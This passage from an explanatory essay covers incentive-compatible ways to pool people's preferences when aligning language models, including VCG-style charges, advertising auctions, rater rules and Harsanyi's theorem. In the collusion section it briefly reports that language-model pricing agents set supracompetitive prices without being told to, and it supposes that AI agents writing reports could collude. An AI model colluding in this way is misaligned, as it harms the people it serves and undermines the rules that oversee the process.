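Sun and colleagues prove that a group can nearly always tell such a lie, provided the trained model gives every reply some positive probability. If a group likes some replies more than others and gives every reply a reward above zero, it has a lie that makes it strictly better off whatever the others report. When rewards must sum to 1, the group can lie by moving a little reported reward from the reply it likes least to the one it likes most.

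The group's favourite reply then becomes more likely and its least favourite less likely, while the probabilities of the remaining replies all rise or all fall. The group gains in both cases, because probability has moved from its least favourite reply to every other reply if they rise, and from every other reply to its favourite if they fall.

A group whose lowest reward is already zero cannot use this lie, and for such groups Sun and colleagues give a more technical condition. With the KL penalty, the condition implies that a group benefits from slightly overstating its reward for any reply it likes better than its average under the trained model, and from slightly understating its reward for any reply it likes less. The scaling of rewards can block some of these lies. For example, a group with rewards of exactly 1 and 0 for two replies cannot exaggerate them further, though it can still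 claim to have more members than it does.

Claiming more members can have the same effect as exaggerating rewards. If the four engineers report their true rewards but say there are eight of them, the totals are 8 and 5. The difference is again 3, so the provider trains the same model.

### The charge

Sun and colleagues' remedy is the weighted VCG payment with the penalty included, which they call the affine maximizer payment. Group i pays

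pᵢ = (the best objective for the other groups without i) − (their objective under the model actually trained)

In both terms, "objective" means the sum of the other groups' values minus the drift penalty. The general formula's division by the group's weight drops out here because each group's total value has a weight of 1.

If the sales staff had the model to themselves, it would give the detailed reply 27 per cent of the time. They would value it at 2.73, and the penalty would be 0.11, which leaves 2.62. Under the shared model they have 2.27 − 0.11 = 2.16. The engineers pay the difference of 0.46, and by the same calculation the sales staff pay 0.08. The next table gives the result of three possible reports by the engineers:

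| Engineers' reported rewards | Share of detailed replies | True value to them | Charge | Final benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 27% | 1.538 | 0 | 1.538 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 (honest) | 73% | 2.462 | 0.462 | 2.000 |
| 1 and 0 | 95% | 2.905 | 1.075 | 1.830 |

Sun and colleagues prove that each group does best by reporting its rewards and size honestly, whatever the other groups report. Charges are never negative, and because all rewards are zero or more, no honest group ends with a negative benefit. Their proof also gives the stronger result that an honest group does at least as well as it would by staying out and using the others' model for free. Staying out would be worth 1.538 to the engineers.

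The penalty also affects who pays. Under a neutral rule, a lone customer pays nothing because it imposes no loss on anyone. Here the penalty has the same effect as adding a participant who wants the model left unchanged. If the engineers were the only customers, the model would give the detailed reply 88 per cent of the time, and they would pay 0.33 for moving it away from the original.

These charges are based on how much each group worsens the outcome for the others, not on the cost of training, so groups that agree may pay much less than the provider spends. The provider keeps the money and reports no valuation, so it serves as the sink and no group's valuation has to be ignored.

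### How much choice the provider has over the charge

Sun and colleagues show that a provider has little room to find a cheaper or simpler charge with the same effect. As with other weighted VCG payments, the provider can change a group's charge only by an amount that depends on the other groups' reports.

When group sizes are public, this follows from a standard theorem and holds for any training rule under which charges can make groups report truthfully. Private sizes complicate the proof because the theorem applies only when reports can change gradually, and a group cannot grow gradually from four members to five. Sun and colleagues solve this by using the fact that a group that likes all replies equally has no influence on the model, whatever its size. They can therefore change a four-member group's reported preferences gradually to indifference, change its reported size to five without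 any effect, and gradually restore the preferences.

The argument requires that small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the trained model. Sun and colleagues prove this for two common penalties, the KL and χ² divergences. In these cases, no truthful, nonnegative charge can ever be lower than theirs. A provider could add a flat fee, but some groups with little influence would then take a net loss.

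The formula works only for objectives that are sums, so it does not apply to rules that multiply the groups' values together or depend only on the value of the worst-off group.

The guarantee about sizes also depends on how much money a unit of reward is worth to each member. Quasi-linear utility here means that every member would pay one unit of money for one unit of reward. If the engineers would each pay two, they would benefit from claiming eight members, and the provider could not distinguish them from eight people who cared half as much. The charge gives groups a reason to reveal how much they would pay, which matches the number of members only if everyone's willingness to pay is the same.

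### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Llama 2 7B, a small open language model from 2023. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. In the other task, summarizing Reddit posts, one group cared about summary quality and the other about faithfulness to the post. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid a new training run for every report, Sun and colleagues trained one model per reward, blended these models in various proportions, and used the rule to choose from the resulting list.

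In the experiments, a group could lie by misstating its size or by mixing the other group's rewards into its own report, with a negative sign if it wanted to push the model away from what the other group liked. Exaggeration increased the group's value from the model, but the charge rose by at least as much, and honesty gave the highest final benefit in every case tested.

Further simulations had three groups, which cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. In one, the groups had 4, 5 and 3 members, and the first group misstated its size:

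| Claimed size | Value to the group | Charge | Final benefit | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Without a charge, a group of four could take over the model completely by claiming to be twelve. The other eight people would get nothing from it, and the total value would fall by over 40 per cent. The charges are also large. Even when it is honest, the group pays more than half of what the model is worth to it. (The figures in this table add up without any drift penalty, so in this simulation the rule was in effect a neutral affine maximizer over a short list of models.)

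A last simulation used random preferences, with five groups and ten possible replies. One group shifted some of its reported reward from its least to its most preferred reply. Doubling a very small shift roughly doubled the group's gain in value but roughly quadrupled its loss after the charge. A group that slightly misreports its preferences, whether by lying or by mistake, therefore loses very little.

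These experiments suggest how much is at stake, but they could hardly have contradicted the theorem. Sun and colleagues found the exact best model on a finite list and calculated the charges by formula, so honesty had to come out best. No people took part, and nobody looked for lies the provider had not thought of.

### When training misses the maximum

The proof that groups do best by reporting honestly assumes that the provider finds the model with the highest objective, but real training only gets near it. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) rules out VCG payments for language models because finding the exact maximum is not feasible and the guarantee can fail without it.

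Suppose the provider stops training early, so that honest reports lead to a model that gives the detailed reply 62 per cent of the time instead of 73. The engineers' final benefit is then 1.972. If they exaggerate by reporting rewards of 0.875 and 0.125, the same shortened training might end at 73 per cent, which would raise their benefit to 2.000 because the exaggeration corrects the provider's mistake.

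This kind of lie is less harmful than it sounds. With these charges, a group's final benefit equals the whole objective minus an amount the group cannot influence. A lie can therefore help the group only if it leads to a better model, judged by the group's true values and the others' reports. A group can gain at most the amount by which training fell short of the maximum, here 0.028. Problems arise when several groups try to correct the training at once, or wrongly predict its outcome. Lying also keeps the provider from learning what the groups really want.

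Choosing exactly the best model from a short list avoids the problem, as long as no group's report affects which models are on the list. The proof requires only that the chosen model be the best of those a group could bring about by changing its report, not the best of all possible models.

Sun and colleagues analyse a different kind of error, in which the provider measures the groups' rewards inaccurately but finds the exact maximum for the measured rewards. If no measured reward is off by more than ε, a group with wᵢ members can gain at most 2wᵢε by lying about its rewards. For a group of 100 members and errors of up to 0.01, this limit is 2, while the highest possible value for the group is 100. They expect groups to be honest when finding and using the best lie would cost more than this limit.

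Calculating the charge also takes a lot of computation, because the provider must know which model it would have trained without each group. Ten groups mean ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first considers only the intermediate versions saved while training the shared model. This requires no extra training and keeps the charges from going negative, but those versions depend on the group's own report, so honesty may no longer be strictly best. The second runs the extra training without the group but stops it early. The group's report then has no effect on that part of the charge, so honesty remains best if the shared model is the exact maximum. But the partly trained model may be worse for the other groups than the shared one, and then the provider has to pay the group.

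### Choosing among sampled replies

Soumalias and colleagues avoid training altogether. In their setting, advertisers want a chatbot's answers to mention their products, and the platform wants the answers to stay useful. For each question, their auction, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. A language model writes a number of candidate replies, such as 20.
2. Each advertiser reports how much every candidate is worth to it.
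3. The platform draws one candidate at random. A candidate's chance is larger if the advertisers' values for it have a higher sum, and if the platform's ordinary model would have been likely to write it.
4. The advertisers pay.

The objective is the sum of the advertisers' values minus a KL penalty for moving away from the ordinary model, so this is also an affine maximizer with equal weights and a bonus. The user asks the question but reports no values, and the bonus represents the user's interest in a good answer.

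Soumalias and colleagues prove that honesty is best for any set of candidates, even a small and unrepresentative one. They derive the payments from a general theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet, but the result can also be seen as another use of the short-list idea. VCG payments fail on the full problem because finding the best of all possible lotteries over replies is infeasible. They work on the sample because finding the best lottery over 20 candidates takes one line of arithmetic, and the draw in step 3 is exactly that lottery. With the adjustment that Soumalias and colleagues recommend, an advertiser's expected benefit is the amount by which its report raises the best objective attainable with those candidates. Sun and colleagues' charge gives a group the same benefit when the models on offer are lotteries over a fixed list.

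The result will be poor if the candidates are poor. The platform's ordinary model rarely mentions brands, so Soumalias and colleagues also tried giving the model a short description of each advertiser before it wrote the candidates. In 1,250 simulated runs with two invented advertisers, four candidates written with the descriptions gave a better result than 20 written without them, and 20 written with them came close to the estimated optimum. This took about as much computing time as five ordinary queries.

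The advertisers supply these descriptions, and the proof takes the candidates as given. An advertiser might therefore gain by embellishing its description if that produced better candidates. Soumalias and colleagues want the descriptions to be factual and easy to check.

Advertisers can also lose money. An advertiser may place a negative value on a reply, such as one that praises a competitor, and staying out of the auction doesn't protect it from such replies. Soumalias and colleagues guarantee only that an advertiser who reports its values honestly, and has no negative value for any candidate reply, will not lose money on average.

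### Token auctions and charges for raters

The first auction of this kind worked one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), each advertiser submits a single bid and has its own language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The auction combines the probabilities into one distribution, draws the next token from it, and repeats until the text is complete.

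The paper assumes only that each advertiser can say, for some pairs of distributions, which one it prefers. Without numerical values, there is no weighted sum to maximize, so the mechanism is not an affine maximizer. Instead, it requires that a higher bid never move the combined distribution away from what the bidder prefers. This condition is enough for an equivalent of the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

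The guarantee covers the bids but not the models, and Soumalias and colleagues object that an advertiser could easily manipulate the result by submitting a false model. They also note that an advertiser may pay for most of a sentence and then lose the one token that matters, such as its name. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) adds that bidding on every token requires a lot of communication.

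Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the idea to raters, the people whose judgments developers use for training. Each rater divides 100 per cent among the possible answers to show how good each one is. In one example, a rater's honest figures for two answers are 60 and 40 per cent, and all the others give 20 and 80. The developer takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales, which gives 33 and 67. If the first rater lies and reports 87 and 13, the result is 60 and 40, which is what that rater wanted.

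Park and colleagues' remedy is to choose the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's opinions, and to charge each rater for the extra distance their report causes for the others. If distance counts as negative value, this rule maximizes the unweighted sum of the raters' values, with no bonus for any distribution, so it is a neutral affine maximizer with equal weights, although they don't use the term. The theorem holds without approximation because the best distribution over a few answers is easy to compute. But it covers only the combined opinion, not the model the developer later trains on it.

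The assumption about money is harder to accept here. Raters work for pay, and the rule assumes that they would give up some of it to bring a model closer to their own views. Many may not care what views the model has, in which case the charge gives them no reason to be careful. *Peer prediction*, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses alongside these proposals, suits such people better. It pays raters according to how their answers compare with those of other raters, without using a weighted sum.

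| Proposal | What the rule adds up | Bonus | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Groups' total rewards | Closeness to the starting model | Affine maximizer, not neutral |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Advertisers' values for a reply | Closeness to the ordinary model | Affine maximizer, not neutral |
| Park and colleagues | Distances from raters' opinions, as negative values | None | Neutral affine maximizer |
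| *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* | No numerical values | None | Not an affine maximizer |

No alignment proposal appears to use the name "neutral affine maximizer", and none of these papers reports a developer that charges people in this way. Sun and colleagues call their fine-tuning service a "potential economic scenario". Park and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most RLHF frameworks did not impose such costs. They suggested that a government could impose them through taxes, or that a large AI company could do so by adjusting raters' pay.

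There may not be demand for such charges yet. Wojtowicz and colleagues think misreporting is not a major issue for today's chatbots, but they expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions with larger consequences.

### Collusion

None of these guarantees covers joint lies. In the city planner's example, persons 2 and 3 can lie together to cut their payments from 1 and 3 to zero. The city still builds the park, so only the planner's revenue falls.

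Other pairs can change the decision. Person 1 prefers the school to the park by 2, and person 2 prefers it by 1. If each reports a value of 20 for the school, it wins with a total of 42. It would still win if either of them were absent, so neither pays. Person 1's final benefit rises from 0 to 2 and person 2's from 3 to 5, while person 3's falls from 3 to 2. The city gets a building worth 9 in total instead of 10. Any two residents who agree can exaggerate enough to outvote the third without paying, so the rule becomes a majority vote.

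Such deals are fragile because each person's lie helps only the other. Once person 2 has reported 20, the school wins whether or not person 1 lies, so person 1 loses nothing by being honest. But if person 1 is honest, person 2 has to pay 3 and ends up with 2, less than the 3 person 2 would have had by being honest too. Colluders need to trust each other or have some way to enforce the deal. Departments that work together every week may well have both.

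If groups let AI agents write their reports, the agents might collude without any agreement to do so. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that language models used as pricing agents have set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. That evidence is about sellers' prices and may not apply to reports to a fine-tuning service.

### One group posing as several

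A participant with several identities can collude without a partner. Suppose person 1 registers as two residents, each of whom reports 20 for the opera house and nothing for the other buildings. The opera house wins with a total of 41, and it would still win if either one of the false residents were removed, so neither pays. Person 1 gets a building they value at 6 for free. As a single resident, they would have had to pay 9 for it.

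Groups that share a language model can save money in this way even if they report their rewards and their total size truthfully. Suppose the four engineers register as two groups of two. The reports add up to the same totals, so the provider trains the same model, but the charges fall:

| How the engineers register | Charge per group | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 4 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
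| Two groups of 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Four groups of 1 | 0.026 | 0.105 |

The total falls because the charge grows faster than a group's influence. A group with half the members moves the model about half as far but pays about a quarter as much. Each small group also pays only for the last part of the shift, as if the other engineers had already made most of it.

Sun and colleagues' result on false sizes covers only the reports that one group can make under one name, so it gives no protection here. The same engineers would lose money by claiming to be a single group of eight, but they save money by pretending to be four separate customers. The provider therefore needs some way other than the charge to know who its customers are. A company that charges its own departments already knows this from its payroll, but a service open to the public would have to verify identities.

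## Aligning a model when nobody pays

The people who rate a language model's replies are normally paid for their time, and nobody charges them for their influence on the model. Without such charges, a weighted sum rewards exaggeration. In the city planner's example with equal weights, person 1 can get the opera house for free by reporting 100 for it instead of 6.

The others can exaggerate in turn, so the reports can grow without limit. If the planner caps them at 10, people can't do better than giving some buildings 10 and the rest 0. The reports then amount to a vote and no longer show how much anyone cares.

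### The impact of a model

In a paper first released in August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues look for rules that remove this incentive without money. They assume that a list of features, such as how detailed or how cautious a reply is, captures everything people care about. The value of a reply to a person is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. The list can include squares and combinations of simpler features, so this assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. They also assume that the designer knows which queries the model will face, and that each query is a choice between two replies.

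Suppose half the queries offer a detailed reply or a brief one, and the other half a cautious reply or a bold one. One rater prefers detailed replies by 3 and bold replies by 1. If the model gives the detailed reply 80 per cent of the time and the cautious one 60 per cent of the time, the rater's average gain over a model that flips a coin is

½ × 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) − ½ × 1 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.4

We can separate what depends on the model from what depends on the rater. The model contributes two numbers, ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 for detail and ½ × 0.1 = 0.05 for caution, and the rater contributes the weights 3 and −1. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the model's numbers its *impact vector*. In general,

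ψ = average over queries z of α_z × (p_z − ½)

where α_z is the difference in features between the two replies and p_z is the probability that the model gives the first one. If θₙ is rater n's list of weights, that rater's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters, because the probabilities depend on them through an S-shaped curve, but it is a linear function of the impact. In the example, the set of possible impacts is a square, because each of the two numbers can be anything from −0.25 to 0.25. More kinds of query give the set more sides, and more features give it more dimensions. It is always convex, because mixing the probabilities of two models mixes their impacts. A designer can therefore choose an impact first and then look for the model that produces it. Wojtowicz and colleagues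 prove that exactly one model produces each impact inside the set, apart from differences that no query would reveal.

Weighted welfare is w₁(θ₁ · ψ) + … + wₙ(θₙ · ψ), which equals (w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ) · ψ. The designer can average everyone's weights and then maximize one linear function over the convex shape. The maximum lies at a corner, where the model always gives the reply with the higher weighted total. A neutral affine maximizer would make the same choice if the alternatives were the possible impacts. There is no penalty for drifting from a starting model and so no bonus. (A real model can only approach the corner, because its parameters would have to grow without limit to make it fully decisive.)

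This reproduces the choice of a neutral affine maximizer but not its payments, so raters still gain by overstating their weights.

### Menus, votes and lotteries

Wojtowicz and colleagues first show what any strategyproof rule without payments must look like. Each participant faces a menu of impacts, like Nisan's price list but without prices. Only the other participants' reports can change the menu, and the rule must select the participant's favourite from it. This is difficult because a single impact must be everyone's favourite from their own menu. Nobody has a full list of the rules that achieve this, so the paper examines two kinds that do.

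One way to keep raters honest without payments is to hold a separate vote on each query. The reply that a rater's reported weights favor gets that rater's vote, however strong the preference is. Any way of counting the votes works, provided that an extra vote for a reply never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides. Honesty is best because a rater's report affects each query only through the vote on it, and voting for the worse reply never helps. By reporting honest weights, the rater casts the best vote on every query. This argument assumes that a rater's total welfare is a sum over queries, so that the answer to one query does not change what the rater wants on another.

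The other rule is a *random dictatorship*, which picks one rater with fixed probabilities and answers as that rater would. This is equivalent to holding a vote on each query and giving each reply with probability equal to its share of the votes. A single model can match these probabilities, or come as close as desired, so the developer need not train a model for every rater and pick one at random.

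Under an equal lottery, the city builds each person's favourite a third of the time, for an average total of 8.67. Drawing a sink at random gave the same average, but it chooses outcomes differently and involves payments.

The probabilities must not depend on anyone's report. The first version of the paper also required the planner to announce them in advance, but the revised version drops this condition because honest reporting is best whatever the probabilities are.

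### Ordinary training as a lottery

Raters usually compare replies rather than report weights, and developers pool the comparisons without regard to who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that training on the pooled comparisons has the same effect on everyone's welfare as answering each query by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. The result assumes that the training queries have the same mix as the queries the model will later face, and that training converges without a drift penalty.

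If every rater always picks the reply they prefer, ordinary RLHF is a vote on each query, and raters do best by choosing honestly. But in the standard model of raters, choices are partly random, and a stronger preference makes them more consistent. A rater who prefers the detailed reply by 1 picks it 73 per cent of the time. If a second rater prefers the brief reply by 1, the trained model gives each reply half the time. The first rater can raise the share of detailed replies to 61 per cent by choosing as if the preference were 3, and to 63 per cent by picking the detailed reply every time.

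In the theory, exaggerating a preference counts as manipulation, but a rater who always picks the reply they like better is usually following instructions. The exaggeration also has a limit, because nobody can pick a reply more than 100 per cent of the time. If all raters reach that limit, the result is again a vote, which ignores how much they care.

### What the lottery loses

Suppose that one user in a hundred values an allergy warning at 1,000, while each of the other 99 finds it a nuisance and values it at −1. The warning is worth 901 in total, so a weighted sum with equal weights always includes it. An equal random dictatorship includes it only 1 per cent of the time, for an average total of about 9, compared with about 450 for a coin flip.

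Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever each person's probability of being chosen as dictator, some set of preferences makes a random dictatorship lose nearly all of the possible gain over a coin flip, or more than all of it. The result requires only two dimensions of impact and at least two people whose welfare counts. They also prove that the loss is small when everyone's weights are close to the average.

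To see how large the loss might be in practice, they fitted weights to people's recorded choices in four settings and calculated the result of an equal random dictatorship. They did not train a language model. The kidney data come from people who each made about 400 choices between two patients. The food data come from 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue, each of whom made 45 choices about who should receive donations. The trolley problems come from Moral Machine, which asked people which of two groups of characters to save. The data on language-model replies cover 2,387 raters.

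| Choices | Average lead of the majority over the minority (percentage points) | Welfare lost | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model replies | 60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided, but still far from the worst case. The last column shows how well the fitted weights predict choices left out of the fitting. For trolley problems they do little better than guessing, and their predictions are so overconfident that they score worse than a coin flip on the standard measure of error. Badly estimated weights can make people seem to disagree more than they do, so 41.8 per cent may be too high. The kidney figure is the most reliable. Adding squared features improved the predictions there, but ignoring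 those features would reduce welfare by only about 1 per cent.

### Limits on harm

On the data on language-model replies, the weighted sum, ordinary RLHF and the lottery each left some raters worse off than a coin flip would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also consider maximizing weighted welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. They prove that this is the same as raising the weights of the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

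Suppose the city may hold lotteries between buildings and promises each resident an average value of at least 2. The park gives person 1 nothing, so the city can no longer choose it with certainty. The best total falls from 10 to 9, which the city can reach by building the school, with values of 2, 5 and 2 for the residents. The rule is equivalent to giving person 1 a weight of 1.5. The weighted totals of all three buildings then tie, and the city can choose the school because it meets the guarantee.

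The extra weight depends on what people report, so this rule is not a neutral affine maximizer, and weighted VCG payments do not make it strategyproof. People can even gain by understating their values. If person 1 halves every number and reports 3, 1 and 0, only one lottery appears to give everyone at least 2. It assigns probability 4/7 to the opera house, 2/7 to the school and 1/7 to the park. Person 1's true average value is then 4, twice the guaranteed minimum, while person 2's falls from 5 to 2.

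A minimum set as a share of each person's own best outcome would defeat this lie, because halving all the numbers would also halve the minimum. Other lies might still work, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that these rules are strategyproof. They also describe a version in which people accept a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough, and another that limits how much the rest of the group can lose by accommodating one person.

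Applying a minimum welfare level to the data on language-model replies kept everyone at or above it but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. A few raters whose welfare was exactly at the minimum accounted for this drop.

### Taking the median

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem at an earlier stage, when the developer still has to estimate each rater's weights from a limited number of comparisons.

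A rater can sometimes gain by reporting a preference they don't have, which goes beyond exaggerating a real one. Suppose rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about humour. Reply A scores ½ on both features, and reply B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on humour. With honest reports, A wins because it has the higher total value, 1 to ¾. If rater 1 pretends to dislike humour as much as they like detail, A's total falls to ½ and B wins, which raises rater 1's value from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against a rule that maximizes the lowest value to any rater.

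One liar can destroy almost all the value. Suppose ten raters each value accuracy at 1 per unit, and an eleventh values warmth at 1 per unit. Reply A has 0.99 units of accuracy, while reply B has 0.01 units of warmth and one unit of emoji, which nobody values. With honest reports, the totals are 9.9 for A and 0.01 for B. If the eleventh rater claims to value emoji at 10 per unit, B wins. The lie works because the cap on reports lets one person outweigh ten honest people with moderate preferences, and a cap of 5 would have prevented it.

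Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. This happens when each rater has a different favourite but all share a second choice they like almost as much. The second choice gives a total welfare of nearly k, but any rule that picks one rater's favourite gets only about 1.

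An equal random dictatorship always reaches this 1/k if no reply has a negative value, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite. It also reaches 1/k in the allergy example, which does have negative values, with an average of 9.01 out of 901 for 100 people. But a coin flip averages 450.5 in that example, so the random dictatorship falls below the coin flip by almost as much as the best possible result exceeds it. The two papers' results differ mainly because Kleine Buening and colleagues measure welfare from zero, while Wojtowicz and colleagues measure it from a coin flip.

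To do better than 1/k, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and propose a rule called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable. The rule has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights instead of the average.
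3. Score each possible model by the lowest value it could have, given the margins of error.
4. Choose the model with the highest score.

The median resists exaggeration. If three raters assign humour the weights 5, −1 and −1, the median is −1, and it remains −1 even if the first rater reports 500.

The added assumption is that the model can vary each feature independently. This excludes the example of replies A and B, where more detail always comes with less humour. Under this assumption, the best model has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of the rest. Only the sign of the median matters, so with accurate estimates and an odd number of raters, the rule is a majority vote on each feature.

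With limited data the rule is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of models that a lie might produce. A rater may still overstate a weight to guard against a flipped sign, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this does not weaken their welfare guarantee.

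That guarantee limits the loss to the sum of two terms, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/n), for d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

The first term is also too optimistic. In the March 2025 version, the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of all the distributions the proof is meant to cover. If 60 per cent of raters value humour at −1 and 40 per cent value it at 2, the average is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The rule then removes the humour even though its total value is positive. The paper has no experiments that might show how often this happens.

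### What payments buy

The city's options with and without payments look like this:

| Rule | Choice | Average total value | Left after payments | Honesty always best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, payments leave the group | Park | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Equal weights, random sink | Each building a third of the time | 8.67 | 8.67 | Yes |
| Equal weights, no payments | Park, if everyone is honest | 10 | 10 | No |
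| Majority vote on each pair | School | 9 | 9 | Only with two options |
| Random dictatorship | Each building a third of the time | 8.67 | 8.67 | Yes |

Payments lead to the best building, but if the money leaves the group, the residents would have been better off with a vote. With the allergy warning, the group does better with payments even if the money leaves. The person who needs the warning would pay 99, the cost to everyone else, and the group would keep 802 of the 901. Payments help most when a few people care far more than the rest, because a vote doesn't measure how much each person cares. They are also less of a loss if the money goes to someone useful, such as the company that trains the model.

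### Do raters misreport?

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe what strategic raters could do, but they don't document any who have done it. Wojtowicz and colleagues remarked that misreporting is not a major issue for today's chatbots, but the revised version of their paper omits the remark. The closest evidence on whether raters misreport strategically comes from people who knew that a system was learning from them.

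In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants used a music recommender twice. Before the second session, they read one of three descriptions of how it learned their tastes, and their behaviour changed according to the description. Nearly half also said they adapted their behaviour in this way on their own platforms, for example by keeping separate accounts for different moods. But these people were shaping their own recommendations, so they had a more direct reason to act strategically than a rater has.

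*The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision Making* comes closer to the rater's position. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers changed them to teach it fairness, whether or not they could benefit from the training. According to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who held out for a fair share even when it cost them a few dollars.

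So some people will pay to influence a model, even for the benefit of strangers. Whether they were misreporting is debatable. They acted differently than they would have in an ordinary game, but they may have shown more accurately how they wanted the AI to behave.

For paid raters, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes no bad intent and predicts that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random. Other raters may have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A strategyproof rule does not help with either problem, because it removes an incentive to lie but does not encourage raters to think about their answers.

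Even when raters are honest and careful, the choice of who rates what can affect the trained model. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used people's past judgments to predict who would call which chatbot replies unsafe, then assigned the replies based on those predictions. They kept each person's workload, the number of judgments per reply and the demographic mix the same. In one design, the share of replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher than under assignments that ignored past judgments. In three other designs, the increase was between 5 and 9 points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance.

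Wojtowicz and colleagues' result on pooled comparisons explains why this works. Ordinary training pools the judgments of whoever was given each query, so the person who assigns the queries also determines how much weight each judge gets.

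## Who sets the weights, and in what unit values are measured

With equal weights, the city builds a park that is worth nothing to person 1. Roberts' theorem singles out weighted sums for their truthfulness, not their fairness. Even if everyone would tell the truth anyway, the planner still needs a reason to add up the numbers and has to decide how much a unit from one person counts against a unit from another.

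### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding people's values together comes from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which concerns choices between lotteries. The standard axioms for such choices, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, require a person's preferences to be consistent. For example, mixing the same chance of a third option into two lotteries must not change which one the person prefers. Anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, and picked the lottery with the highest average utility.

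Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the version that alignment researchers use. It has three main conditions:

- Every person obeys the axioms.
- The AI system that acts for them obeys the axioms too.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the system.

If people also agree about the probabilities, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with fixed weights.

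The proof first shows that the system must be indifferent whenever everyone else is. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the system prefers A. Adding to B a tiny chance of an improvement everyone wants makes everyone prefer B, while the system still prefers A, which breaks the third condition. So the system's utility can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each person the average of their two utilities, and it must give the system the average of its own. Apart from an added constant, only a weighted sum behaves this way, and the third condition means that no weight needs to be negative.

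This argument about indifference comes from the essay *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection. The essay warns that an AI built on any other rule may make a choice that is bad for everyone, and it argues mainly against adding a term for equality.

A system that penalizes inequality can favor an option that everyone likes less than an alternative. For example, option X gives two people utilities of 4 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 4, and Z gives them 1 each. If the system scores each option by total utility minus the gap between the two people's utilities, X and Y score 0 and Z scores 2, so it ranks Z above a coin toss between X and Y. But both people would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 2.

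Someone who cares about equality can reply that fairness concerns people's chances, so the system should multiply their average utilities. The toss then scores 4, Z scores 1, and X and Y score 0. This respects unanimity but breaks the axioms, because the system ranks the toss above both of its outcomes. A comment on the essay makes the same point with two agents, one of which wants to turn most of the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. If each has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, only a lottery leaves neither worse off than fighting would.

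One reply in that discussion was that the parties can toss the coin first and then build a system that obeys the axioms. The objector answered that the parties would then have chosen the lottery themselves, which is the hard part. Tossing a coin is an ordinary way to be fair when two people cannot share something, so the second condition is the easiest of the three to doubt.

### What the theorem leaves open

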